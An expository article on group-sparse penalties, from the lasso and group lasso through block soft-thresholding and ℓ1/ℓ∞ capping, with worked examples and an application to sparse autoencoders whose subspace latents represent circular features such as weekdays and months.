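# Group-sparse penalties and block thresholding, from the group lasso to sparse autoencoders with subspace latents

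## Background: blocks of coefficients, sparse penalties and sparse autoencoders

Group-sparse estimation is a family of methods in statistics, signal processing and machine learning for fitting linear models whose coefficients come in blocks. These methods set some blocks entirely to zero and let the coefficients in the other blocks vary. The best-known method, the group lasso, comes from regression. Interpretability researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, networks that break the internal activity of a language or vision model into parts a person can examine.

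### The shared problem

Regression and sparse coding both approximate a vector x by a linear combination of the rows d₁, …, d_c of a matrix D, called the dictionary. The coefficients z = (z₁, …, z_c) should make zD = z₁d₁ + … + z_c d_c close to x, and only a few of them should be nonzero. In regression, x holds the observed responses and each row of D holds one predictor's values across the same observations. (Statisticians usually write this with columns, as y ≈ Xβ, which is the same equation transposed.) In sparse coding, x is a single data point, such as an image patch, and D is also unknown and must work for many data points at once.

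Both tasks lead to the same kind of objective: minimize ½‖x − zD‖² + λΩ(z). The first term measures the misfit, Ω is a penalty on the coefficients, and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty's weight. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) treats this objective in general form. The obvious penalty, the count of nonzero coefficients, makes the minimization a hard combinatorial search, since c candidates allow 2^c subsets.

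### The lasso and soft-thresholding

The usual solution is to replace the count with the ℓ1 norm, |z₁| + … + |z_c|. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, named the resulting regression method the lasso. He wanted to combine the merits of best-subset selection and ridge regression. Best-subset selection gives a short list of predictors, but a small change in the data can produce a very different list. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, is stable but never sets any coefficient to zero. In Tibshirani's example, with eight clinical measures as predictors of prostate-specific antigen, the lasso kept the same three predictors as best-subset selection. Subset selection tended to give these predictors larger coefficients than the full least-squares fit did, while the lasso gave them smaller ones.

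The reason is easiest to see when the rows of D are orthonormal, that is, of unit length and mutually perpendicular. The problem then splits into one small problem per coefficient: minimize ½(z − a)² + λ|z|, where a is the least-squares value. The solution is scalar soft-thresholding,

z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

With λ = 1, the lasso shrinks a coefficient of 3 to 2 and sets a coefficient of 0.4 to 0. For the first coefficient, the objective is 2.5 at z = 2, compared with 3 at z = 3 and 4.5 at z = 0. Ridge regression with penalty ½λz² would halve both coefficients, to 1.5 and 0.2. Subset selection would keep the 3 unchanged and drop the 0.4. The lasso therefore selects and shrinks in one operation, and it reduces the magnitude of every surviving coefficient by λ, however large the coefficient is.

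### Subgradients and proximal operators

The function |z| has a kink at zero, where it has no ordinary derivative. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of any straight line that touches the function's graph there and never rises above it. For |z|, the only subgradient at z = 2 is 1, while at z = 0 every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, call the set of all subgradients at a point the subdifferential, and they use the fact that a point minimizes a convex function exactly when the subdifferential there contains zero.

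The test gives soft-thresholding. At z = 0, the subdifferential of ½(z − a)² + λ|z| is the interval [−a − λ, −a + λ], which contains zero exactly when |a| ≤ λ. At a positive z, the condition is z − a + λ = 0, so z = a − λ. The minimizer can be exactly zero because λ|z| has a kink there, with subgradients filling the interval [−λ, λ], and one of them balances any a in that range.

The proximal operator of a penalty f takes a vector v to the minimizer of f(z) + ½‖z − v‖². Parikh and Boyd describe the output as a compromise between making f small and staying near v. For f(z) = |z|, the proximal operator is soft-thresholding again, so v = 3 gives 2. Davenport (2021) writes out the same identity case by case for the lasso in lecture notes from Georgia Tech. If f is a sum of terms over separate coordinates or blocks of coordinates, its proximal operator acts on each coordinate or block independently.

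### Why coefficients come in blocks

The lasso penalizes each coefficient separately, but coefficients often belong in groups. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, start from categorical predictors, called factors. A blood group with four levels enters a regression as three derived columns, known as dummy variables. The analyst wants to know whether blood group matters, so the three coefficients should be kept or dropped together. The same holds when an analyst describes a smooth effect of age through several basis functions. Yuan and Lin object that the plain lasso selects based on the strength of individual columns, so it often includes more factors than necessary. They also object that its result depends on how the analyst coded each factor, even when two codings describe the same model.

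A small example shows the second problem. The block u = (3, 4) has Euclidean length ‖u‖ = 5. Scalar soft-thresholding with λ = 1 gives (2, 3), which has length about 3.6 and a slightly different direction. If we rotate the axes so that the first one runs along u, the same point has coordinates (5, 0), and soft-thresholding gives (4, 0), which has length 4 and the same direction as u. With λ = 3.5, the original coordinates give (0, 0.5), so one coefficient becomes zero and the direction changes to that of the second axis, while the rotated coordinates give (1.5, 0), which keeps the direction of u. The results differ because the ℓ1 norm depends on the choice of axes. It is 7 in the original coordinates and 5 in the rotated ones. The Euclidean length is 5 in both, which is why block methods, such as the block soft-threshold, use it to decide how to threshold a block. The block u = (3, 4) is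 the running example from here on.

Blocks also arise when one set of predictors is used to predict several outputs. Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2011), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, arrange the coefficients for p predictors and K outputs in a p × K matrix. Each row holds one predictor's coefficients, so a zero row means that the predictor is irrelevant to all K outputs. They compared a penalty on the row lengths with K separate lassos. When the coefficient vectors of the different outputs are suitably orthogonal, the row penalty finds the nonzero rows with up to K times fewer observations. For some correlated designs the separate lassos need fewer observations, so whether grouping helps depends on the data.

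In general notation, z splits into G blocks z₁, …, z_G of b coefficients each, and D_g contains the b dictionary rows for block g. The combination is then z₁D₁ + … + z_G D_G. The rows of D_g can be measured predictors or directions that together span one feature inside a neural network.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents each token of its input as a vector of d numbers, the activation x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes x as another vector, z, and then reconstructs x from z. In the notation of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the encoder computes z = ReLU(xW), where W is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than d. The decoder multiplies z by a second learned matrix, D, to give the reconstruction zD.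 Training adjusts W and D together to make the reconstruction loss ‖x − zD‖² small, while a penalty or a cap keeps most latents at zero. The rows of D have unit length, because otherwise scaling D up and z down would reduce an ℓ1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

This is sparse coding, except that an SAE computes z in a single pass through the encoder, whereas the lasso solves a minimization for every x. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) observe in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that, for a given dictionary, no encoder can reach a lower penalized loss than exact minimization would. In the lasso, the penalty directly affects which coefficients are active and how large they are, but in an SAE, a penalty in the training loss only influences which weights the network learns. After training, the encoder's nonlinearity alone determines which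 latents are active and how large they are.

Sparse autoencoders use more latents than dimensions because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, feature directions must overlap, and a readout along one direction picks up traces of others. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that in small trained models a nonlinear decoder suppresses this interference but also shrinks the nonzero values. The lasso has the same tradeoff between producing clean zeros and keeping the other values at their correct size.

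In a standard SAE, latent j can add only a non-negative multiple of the row d_j to the reconstruction. Each latent therefore represents one direction, and its value measures how much of that direction is present. This design suits the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every concept in a model corresponds to one direction and an activation is a sparse sum of these directions.

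### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that do not fit this picture. They define a feature as a vector-valued function of the input that is active on only some inputs. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift split it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent and so form a reducible feature. A code with one coordinate per dog breed would be reducible because only one breed is present at a time. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates constrain each other and both are nonzero at most points.

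To search for such features, Engels and colleagues clustered SAE decoder rows by cosine similarity and looked at what each cluster reconstructed. The days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles in both the small language model GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. When they moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answers shifted to match. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation.

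In their account, the ℓ1 penalty leads an SAE to spread one circle over many latents. Two latents along the axes can reconstruct the point u = (3, 4) with an ℓ1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single latent in the direction of u, (0.6, 0.8), reconstructs it with a penalty of 5. Training therefore favours extra directions, each suited to one part of the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi examined 77 latents that respond to month names in an SAE for Mistral 7B. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation.

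Researchers disagree about how much the circles show about a model's own workings. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied month questions in Llama-3.1-8B, which also represents the months in a circle. They found that the model computes an ordinary sum (for six months after August, 6 + 8 = 14) and then maps 14 back to February, rather than adding around the circle. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues if later layers read the starting month from the circle and do the addition elsewhere, but it is evidence against the idea that the model calculates with the circle.

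Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between neighbouring days on the ring carry meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that the representation of "very early on Tuesday" shifts towards Monday, as if the ring encoded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They interpret these results as evidence that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

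This result is less of a problem for ordinary SAEs than the descriptions of rings suggest, because seven latents, one per day, can represent seven spokes perfectly well. However, they use seven directions for a two-dimensional plane, and they lose the calendar order, which no single latent contains. Weekdays are also discrete. Bhalla and colleagues report curved arrangements for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and colour, for which there is no short list of spokes. Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to later work.

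They also found that distance from the centre carries information. When a prompt was evenly undecided between two days, the representation stayed close to one day's direction but moved towards the centre, to a radius 21 to 27% smaller than for a definite day. A method meant to recover such features therefore has to preserve the vector's length within the plane as well as its direction.

### Subspace latents and the block gate

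A subspace latent is an autoencoder unit whose value is a short vector z_g instead of a single number, and whose decoder is a set of rows D_g that span a subspace. If D_g consists of two orthonormal directions and z_g = u = (3, 4), the unit adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction. For a weekday unit, the direction of z_g within the plane would give the day, and its length would give how strongly that day is present. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of such contributions, and point out that only the Euclidean length of z_g is independent of the basis chosen for the subspace. The model then selects only a few concepts at a time but can use all the coordinates of each one it selects. In the example from *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit.

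A block gate switches a unit on or off according to ‖z_g‖, but gates that look alike can treat the blocks they keep differently. With a threshold of 1, a soft gate shrinks u = (3, 4) from length 5 to length 4, while a hard gate leaves it unchanged. A design's name does not reliably indicate whether it shrinks the blocks it keeps. According to *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), the released code for one "group lasso" gate does not, although the textbook method does. For each published design, we therefore need to establish which classical mechanism its block gate is based on and how that mechanism affects the size of the blocks it keeps.

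## The group lasso penalty and the block soft-threshold

The lasso can remove a block only by removing its coefficients one at a time. The group lasso penalizes the length of each block, so it keeps or removes the block as a unit. The idea goes back to Bakin's 1999 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive regression and model selection in data mining problems*. Bakin kept the lasso's least-squares fit but replaced the limit on the sum of absolute coefficients with one that allows any grouping of a model's basis functions. The resulting method, Probing Least Absolute Squares Modelling (PLASM), selects whole groups and is the same as the lasso when every group has a single member.

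Block thresholds appeared in signal processing at about the same time. *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (Huang, Breheny and Ma, 2012) cites 2001 work by Antoniadis and Fan on wavelets, which represent a signal as a sum of short waves at different scales. They shrank the wavelet coefficients in blocks, with rules that included the soft and hard block thresholds. Yuan and Lin credited the penalty to Bakin, called it the group lasso and made it standard in regression. Textbooks such as Lu's *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) now include a section on it.

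In the notation for blocks, the group lasso solves

minimize ½‖x − (z₁D₁ + … + z_G D_G)‖² + λ(w₁‖z₁‖ + … + w_G‖z_G‖),

where w_g is a positive weight for block g. The sum in the second bracket is the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm. Bach and colleagues note that it behaves like an ℓ1 norm on the list of block lengths, so it encourages some of the lengths to be zero. Inside a block, the Euclidean norm does not encourage zeros. Bakin's version limits the size of the coefficients and Yuan and Lin's penalizes it, but this makes little difference, because under weak conditions each value of the limit gives the same solution as some value of λ.

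### Weights for blocks of different sizes

Yuan and Lin set w_g = √p_g, where p_g is the number of coefficients in block g. Huang and colleagues explain that this weight keeps larger blocks from overwhelming smaller ones. For example, suppose a block contains only noise, and each of its least-squares coefficients has standard deviation 1. The block's typical length is then √p_g, which is 1 for a single coefficient and 4 for a block of sixteen. With a threshold of 3 for every block, a single noise coefficient survives about 0.3% of the time, while a noise block of sixteen survives about 91% of the time. The weight √p_g raises the larger block's threshold to 12, which a noise block of that size almost never reaches.

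Yuan and Lin also chose the weight √p_g for a reason that comes from the analysis of variance (ANOVA). In a balanced design, where every combination of factor levels has the same number of observations, the standard test for a factor divides its sum of squares by its number of coefficients and compares the result with the noise. With the weight √p_g, the group lasso keeps a block with least-squares coefficients u_g exactly when ‖u_g‖²/p_g > λ², so it ranks factors by the same quantity as the test.

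In other words, a block survives when the root-mean-square size of its coefficients exceeds λ. This rule can miss a strong effect in a large block. A coefficient of 10 passes a threshold of 3 on its own, but if it shares a block with fifteen zeros, the root-mean-square size is 2.5 and the rule sets the whole block to zero. When all blocks have the same size b, λ can absorb the common factor √b. From here on, θ = λw_g stands for the threshold of a single block.

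### The kink at zero

The penalty can set whole blocks to zero because it uses the length ‖z_g‖ rather than its square. If a single block has least-squares value u and z moves a short distance t from zero in the direction of u, the misfit ½‖z − u‖² falls by t‖u‖ − ½t² and the penalty θ‖z‖ rises by θt. When θ is at least ‖u‖, this move increases the objective however small t is, so zero is the best choice. A squared penalty ½μ‖z‖² rises by only ½μt². If u is nonzero, this is less than the fall in the misfit for small t, so the solution is zero only if u is zero.

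Squaring the block lengths also makes the grouping irrelevant, because their sum is then the sum of all the squared coefficients, which is the ridge penalty. Bach and colleagues write its proximal operator as u/(1 + μ), which halves every block when μ = 1.

By contrast, squaring the whole sum of lengths leaves the set of solutions across all λ unchanged because, as Bach and colleagues point out, a limit on the square of a norm is also a limit on the norm itself. For example, suppose the blocks are (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), with lengths 5 and 1, and the penalty is ½(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)². The solution has lengths 2.5 and 0, the same as for the ordinary group lasso with λ = 2.5. The second block is zero because, once the first block is nonzero, this penalty still has a kink at z₂ = 0.

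Yuan and Lin illustrate the kinks by plotting the surface on which the penalty equals 1, for a model with one block of two coefficients and one block with a single coefficient. For the group lasso, the surface consists of two cones joined at their circular bases. At the two tips the pair of coefficients is zero, and on the circle the single coefficient is zero. The surface has no other corners or edges, so the penalty does not favour solutions in which only one member of the pair is zero. The ℓ1 penalty gives an octahedron, which also has corners on the axes of the pair, and the ridge penalty gives a sphere, which has no corners.

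### Deriving the block soft-threshold

Suppose that all the rows of the dictionary are orthonormal, and write u_g = xD_gᵀ for the least-squares coefficients of block g. Up to a constant, the misfit is then the sum of the terms ½‖z_g − u_g‖², so the problem separates into one small problem for each block:

minimize ½‖z − u‖² + θ‖z‖.

The minimizer is the proximal operator of θ‖z‖ at u. To find when it is zero, we need the subgradients of the Euclidean norm at zero. A vector s is a subgradient there if s·z ≤ ‖z‖ for every z. Every s of length at most 1 satisfies this, because s·z ≤ ‖s‖‖z‖. For a longer s, the inequality fails at z = s, where the left side is ‖s‖² and the right side is the smaller number ‖s‖. The subdifferential at zero is therefore the ball of radius 1. For the absolute value |z|, the corresponding set is the interval from −1 to 1.

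The subdifferential of the whole objective at z = 0 consists of the vectors −u + θs with ‖s‖ ≤ 1. It contains zero exactly when u = θs for some such s, which means

‖u‖ ≤ θ.

This is the zero condition. It concerns the block as a whole, and no single coefficient decides it.

If ‖u‖ is greater than θ, the solution has some positive length r. All vectors of length r have the same penalty, so the best of them is the one closest to u. Expanding the square gives ½‖z − u‖² = ½r² − z·u + ½‖u‖², which is smallest when z points in the same direction as u. The solution is therefore z = r·u/‖u‖, and only r remains to be found. On this line the objective is

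½(r − ‖u‖)² + θr, with r ≥ 0,

which is the scalar lasso problem for the number ‖u‖. Its solution is r = max(‖u‖ − θ, 0). Putting the direction back gives the block soft-threshold,

z = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) · u,

with z = 0 when u = 0. Huang and colleagues describe it as soft-thresholding of a vector's length that leaves the direction unchanged.

For u = (3, 4) and θ = 2, block soft-thresholding shortens u from length 5 to 3. It multiplies u by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, which gives (1.8, 2.4). The objective at this point is 2 + 6 = 8, compared with 10 at z = u and 12.5 at z = 0. Scalar soft-thresholding at 2 gives (1, 2), which turns the vector about 10 degrees towards the second axis. The block (0.6, 0.8) is set to zero because its length, 1, is less than θ. The following table adds two more blocks for which block and scalar soft-thresholding differ.

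| Least-squares block u | Block soft-threshold, θ = 2 | Scalar soft-threshold at 2 | Ridge, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1.8, 2.4) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (0.5, 4) | (0.25, 2.02) | (0, 2) | (0.25, 2) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) |

In the third row, the large coefficient keeps the small one in the model. In the fourth, neither coefficient would pass the threshold alone, but their combined length of 2.12 is just enough to keep both in the model.

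### The operator as a projection

The block soft-threshold can also be written as u minus its projection onto the ball of radius θ around zero, where the projection is the point of the ball nearest to u. With θ = 2, the projection of (3, 4) is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (1.8, 2.4). The block (0.6, 0.8) lies inside the ball, so it is its own projection and the difference is zero. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) gives both forms of the operator for sparse coding with a dictionary.

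Bach and colleagues show that the proximal operator of any norm has this form if the ball is defined by the dual norm. The dual norm of v is the largest value of v·z over all z whose original norm is at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the ball for the group lasso is round. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the largest absolute entry, and its ball of radius 2 is a square in the plane. The point of this square nearest to (3, 4) is the corner (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, 2), the result of scalar soft-thresholding. The lasso changes the vector's direction because this corner does not lie on the line from the origin to (3, 4).

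### The zero condition for a general dictionary

If the rows of different blocks are not perpendicular, the blocks affect one another, and the formula no longer gives the full solution in one step. The zero condition still holds in a modified form. Yuan and Lin show that a block is zero in the solution when

‖(x − zD)D_gᵀ‖ ≤ λw_g.

Since z_g is zero, x − zD is the part of x that the other blocks leave unexplained. The block stays at zero if its rows match this remainder too weakly. As long as the rows within each block are orthonormal, the block soft-threshold still gives the best value of one block with the others fixed, and Yuan and Lin's algorithm is based on this.

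The condition also gives the smallest λ at which every block is zero. The remainder is then x itself, so this λ is the largest of the values ‖xD_gᵀ‖/w_g. With orthonormal rows, weights of 1 and the two blocks (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), both blocks are zero for λ ≥ 5, only the first is nonzero for 1 ≤ λ < 5, and both are nonzero for λ < 1.

### The group lasso in Yuan and Lin's experiments

Yuan and Lin also used the block soft-threshold to estimate how many free parameters a fitted model has, which they needed to choose λ. With an orthonormal design, their estimate adds 1 for each surviving block, plus p_g − 1 times the ratio of the block's length after thresholding to its length before. For (3, 4) with θ = 2, this gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 parameters. The block's length counts as a full parameter because making u slightly longer lengthens the output by the same amount. Its direction counts as only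 0.6 of a parameter because moving u slightly sideways moves the output 0.6 times as far.

They compared the group lasso with least angle regression (LARS), which is closely related to the lasso and selects individual columns, and with backward stepwise elimination, which starts with all the factors and drops them one by one. In one simulation, 3 of 15 categorical factors affected the response, and each of the 200 runs had 50 observations. The average model error was 1.31 for the group lasso, 1.72 for LARS and 2.39 for stepwise elimination. The group lasso beat stepwise elimination in all four of their simulations. It beat LARS in three, and in the fourth, which used only continuous factors, the difference was not significant.

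The group lasso was less successful at finding the right factors. In the simulation with three relevant factors, it kept 8.8 on average, compared with 10.4 for LARS and 5.9 for stepwise elimination. Huang and colleagues suspect that the group lasso shares a known weakness of the lasso, which shrinks large coefficients too much and then includes irrelevant variables to compensate. They also cite theoretical results in which the group lasso has smaller errors than the lasso when the true nonzero coefficients fit into a small number of groups.

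In their real-data example, Yuan and Lin modeled the birth weights of 189 babies using eight predictors describing the mother. They represented the mother's age and weight by cubic polynomials, fitted the models to 151 babies and tested them on the rest. The group lasso dropped only the number of visits to a physician. Stepwise elimination also dropped the mother's weight and her history of hypertension, and its prediction error was about 6% higher. This comparison used a single split of a small data set, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations. Yuan and Lin left out LARS because its performance depends on how the analyst codes the categorical predictors.

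### Rotating the basis inside a block

The group lasso avoids this dependence as long as the analyst codes each factor with orthonormal columns. Yuan and Lin state this without proof, but the proof is short. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the axes inside block g. In the new basis, the dictionary rows are QD_g and the coefficients are z_gQᵀ. The block contributes the same vector, because z_gQᵀQD_g = z_gD_g. The coefficient vector also keeps its length, because ‖z_gQᵀ‖² = z_gQᵀQz_gᵀ = ‖z_g‖². Neither the misfit nor the penalty changes, so the solution in the new basis is the old solution in new coordinates. The same blocks stay nonzero, and each adds the same vector to the fit.

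If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along u = (3, 4), u has coordinates (5, 0), and the block soft-threshold with θ = 2 gives (3, 0). This is the same point as the result in the original basis, (1.8, 2.4), whereas scalar soft-thresholding gives different points in the two bases.

Conversely, suppose that a penalty is separable, meaning that it is a sum of terms ω_g(z_g) with one term per block, and that rotations and reflections inside a block don't change the penalty. Then each ω_g depends on z_g only through ‖z_g‖. To prove this, let a and b be two different vectors of equal length in the same block. Reflection across the hyperplane through zero perpendicular to a − b maps a to b and leaves the penalty unchanged, so ω_g(a) = ω_g(b).

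The term could still be the length, its square, or a count that is 1 for any nonzero block. If multiplying a block by any positive factor must multiply its penalty by the same factor, the term must be a constant times the length, which gives the weighted ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty. The argument that the solution lies along u also applies to the other functions, because it requires only that vectors of equal length have equal penalties. Every penalty of this kind therefore preserves the direction of a surviving block, and two such penalties can differ only in how they change its length.

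Rotation invariance suits a subspace latent because the latent's plane often has no natural axes. For example, the decoder can describe the plane containing the circle of weekdays with any two perpendicular directions in it. Suppose this circle has radius 5. The block soft-threshold with θ = 2 shrinks it to radius 3, which preserves every angle but biases any use of the feature's length. Scalar soft-thresholding at 2 distorts the circle, because any point within about 24 degrees of an axis loses its smaller coordinate and lands on that axis. This happens to about 52% of the circle, and two neighbouring days that fell in the same region would then differ only in length. The arbitrary choice of basis would determine which days were affected.

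In some blocks, the individual axes have a meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of genes in the same biological pathway. A researcher may want to know which pathways matter and which genes within them matter, and a rotated mixture of genes would be hard to interpret. The group lasso cannot select genes within a pathway, because it generally leaves every coefficient in a surviving block nonzero. Huang and colleagues contrast this example with a smooth effect described by several basis functions. Those functions are artificial, so selecting among them is usually of no interest. A plane with arbitrary axes is like the smooth effect.

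The invariance proof requires the rows of D_g to be orthonormal before and after the change of basis only because orthonormal rows make ‖z_g‖ equal to the length of the block's contribution, z_gD_g. When the rows are not orthonormal, Huang and colleagues recommend penalizing ‖z_gD_g‖ directly.

### The group lasso as a prior

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that x equals zD plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and that the blocks have independent priors with densities proportional to exp(−λ‖z_g‖). The negative log posterior density is then the group lasso objective with weights of 1, up to a constant, so the group lasso solution is the most probable value of z given x.

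This prior is also rotation invariant, so all directions within a block are equally likely. The length of a block of b coefficients has a gamma distribution with mean b/λ, so a larger λ implies shorter blocks on average. The prior gives no positive probability to a block that is exactly zero, but the estimate can still be zero because it is the peak of the posterior density, and the kink can put that peak exactly at zero. A spike-and-slab prior gives exact zeros a positive probability and leads to a penalty on the number of active blocks instead of their lengths.

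## The ℓ1/ℓ∞ and sparse-group penalties

The group lasso penalizes each block by its Euclidean length, which treats all directions inside the block alike. Two common variants lack this property. The ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty uses the block's largest absolute coefficient instead, and the sparse-group lasso adds an ordinary ℓ1 penalty to the Euclidean length. Both still set whole blocks to zero, but their effect on a surviving block depends on the choice of axes.

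### Penalizing the largest coefficient

The ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty is

λ(‖z₁‖_∞ + … + ‖z_G‖_∞),

where ‖z_g‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in block g. For the blocks (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) the sum in brackets is 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, while the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm is 5 + 1 = 6.

Turlach, Venables and Wright proposed this penalty in 2005 for regressions with several responses and a common set of predictors. They called the method the simultaneous lasso, according to Liu, Palatucci and Zhang (2009), in *Blockwise Coordinate Descent Procedures for the Multi-task Lasso*. Each block holds one predictor's coefficients for all the responses. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, point out that penalizing the largest coefficient in each block is a natural choice here because once a predictor has a nonzero coefficient for one response, its coefficients for the other responses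 add nothing to the penalty until they exceed it in size.

Liu and colleagues used the penalty on very large blocks. They predicted brain scans of people thinking about a noun from how often that noun occurs near other words in a large body of text. The candidate predictors were about 50,000 words, and each block held one word's coefficients for some 20,000 points in the brain. For most of the nine participants, the words the method selected predicted the scans better than 25 verbs that neuroscientists had chosen by hand.

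### The operator as a cap

With orthonormal rows, the problem again separates into one small problem per block: minimize ½‖z − u‖² + λ‖z‖_∞. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, so by the projection rule for norms the solution is

z = u − (the projection of u onto the ℓ1 ball of radius λ).

The ℓ1 ball of radius λ is the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most λ. The zero condition is ‖u‖₁ ≤ λ, because u then lies in the ball and is its own projection, so z = 0.

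If ‖u‖₁ is greater than λ, the projection is the vector p closest to u that satisfies ‖p‖₁ ≤ λ. This is the lasso for orthonormal rows, written with a limit instead of a penalty, so its solution is scalar soft-thresholding at some level c. Subtracting the result from u leaves two cases. A coefficient smaller than c has projection zero, so it keeps its value. A coefficient larger than c has projection |u_j| − c in absolute value, so subtraction brings it down to exactly c. The operator therefore caps the block at the level c and leaves everything below the cap alone. The amounts it removes must add up to λ, which fixes c:

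max(|u₁| − c, 0) + … + max(|u_b| − c, 0) = λ.

For u = (3, 4) and λ = 2, the cap is 2.5, because it removes 0.5 from the first coefficient and 1.5 from the second, which add up to λ. The projection is (0.5, 1.5) and the result is (2.5, 2.5). The objective at the result is 1.25 + 5 = 6.25, compared with 8 at u, 12.5 at zero and 6.8 at (1.8, 2.4), the output of the block soft-threshold.

Liu and colleagues call this operation Winsorization, the statistical term for replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, and give the cap in closed form. For each m, subtracting λ from the sum of the m largest absolute values and dividing by m gives a candidate, and the cap is the largest candidate. For (3, 4) with λ = 2, the candidates are 4 − 2 = 2 and (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5, so the cap is 2.5.

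The operator can leave small coefficients unchanged where the lasso would set them to zero. With λ = 2, it maps (0.5, 3, 4) to (0.5, 2.5, 2.5), while scalar soft-thresholding at 2 gives (0, 1, 2).

### Tied coefficients and the choice of axes

As λ grows from zero, the cap first lowers only the 4 in u = (3, 4). The block reaches (3, 3) at λ = 1, and both coefficients then fall together until they reach zero at λ = 7. They stay tied because the ℓ∞ norm has kinks away from zero. At a point with two equal positive coefficients, its subgradients are all the vectors (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1, so many different inputs can give the same output. With λ = 2, every u on the line segment from (2.5, 4.5) to (4.5, 2.5) gives (2.5, 2.5), although the directions of the segment's endpoints differ by about 32 degrees. Bach and colleagues describe the preference for coefficients of equal magnitude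 as a possible undesired effect of the ℓ∞ norm.

The ties also depend on the basis. If the first axis runs along u, the block is (5, 0) and the result is (3, 0), which has length 3 and points along u. In the original basis, the result has length 3.54 and is rotated about 8 degrees from u towards the diagonal. The basis can also determine whether the block survives. With λ = 6, the result in the original basis is (0.5, 0.5), because 3 + 4 = 7 is greater than 6, but in the rotated basis the sum is only 5, so the result is zero.

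Both effects would damage a subspace latent. Suppose a model represents the twelve months at equal spacing on a circle of radius 5, with one month on the first axis, and λ = 2. The months at 30 and 60 degrees have coordinates (4.33, 2.5) and (2.5, 4.33). The cap is 2.42 for each, so both become (2.42, 2.42) and cannot be distinguished later in the computation. The same happens in the other three quadrants, which leaves eight distinct points for twelve months. If we turn the axes by 15 degrees, all twelve stay distinct. In either basis, about 37% of the circle is mapped onto the diagonals, and the arbitrary choice of basis determines which months are in that part. The block soft-threshold keeps all twelve months distinct in every basis.

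### Two regressions with partly shared predictors

Equal magnitudes can be a reasonable assumption when a block collects one predictor's coefficients in several similar regressions. Negahban and Wainwright worked out how much the penalty helps in that setting and how much it hurts when the assumption fails. They considered two regressions with p candidate predictors. In each regression, s predictors have nonzero coefficients, and a fraction α of these have nonzero coefficients in both. The design matrices have independent standard Gaussian entries.

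For large problems, they proved that the ℓ1/ℓ∞ method changes sharply from failing to succeeding at finding the nonzero coefficients and their signs. The change comes when the number of observations per regression passes

(4 − 3α) · s · log(p − (2 − α)s).

Two separate lassos need about 2s · log(p − s) observations. When s is small compared with p, the logarithms for the two methods are nearly equal, so the ℓ1/ℓ∞ method needs about (4 − 3α)/2 times as many observations as the lassos. The ratio is ½ when the regressions share all their relevant predictors and 2 when they share none. It equals 1 at α = 2/3, so the ℓ1/ℓ∞ method needs fewer observations only if the regressions share more than two thirds of their relevant predictors.

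For p = 512 and s = 51, the formulas give about 626 observations for the lassos. The ℓ1/ℓ∞ method needs about 313 with complete overlap and about 957 with an overlap of 0.3. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 predictors and overlaps from 0.1 to 1, the method went from failure to success close to the predicted thresholds, so the result is useful for problems of moderate size too.

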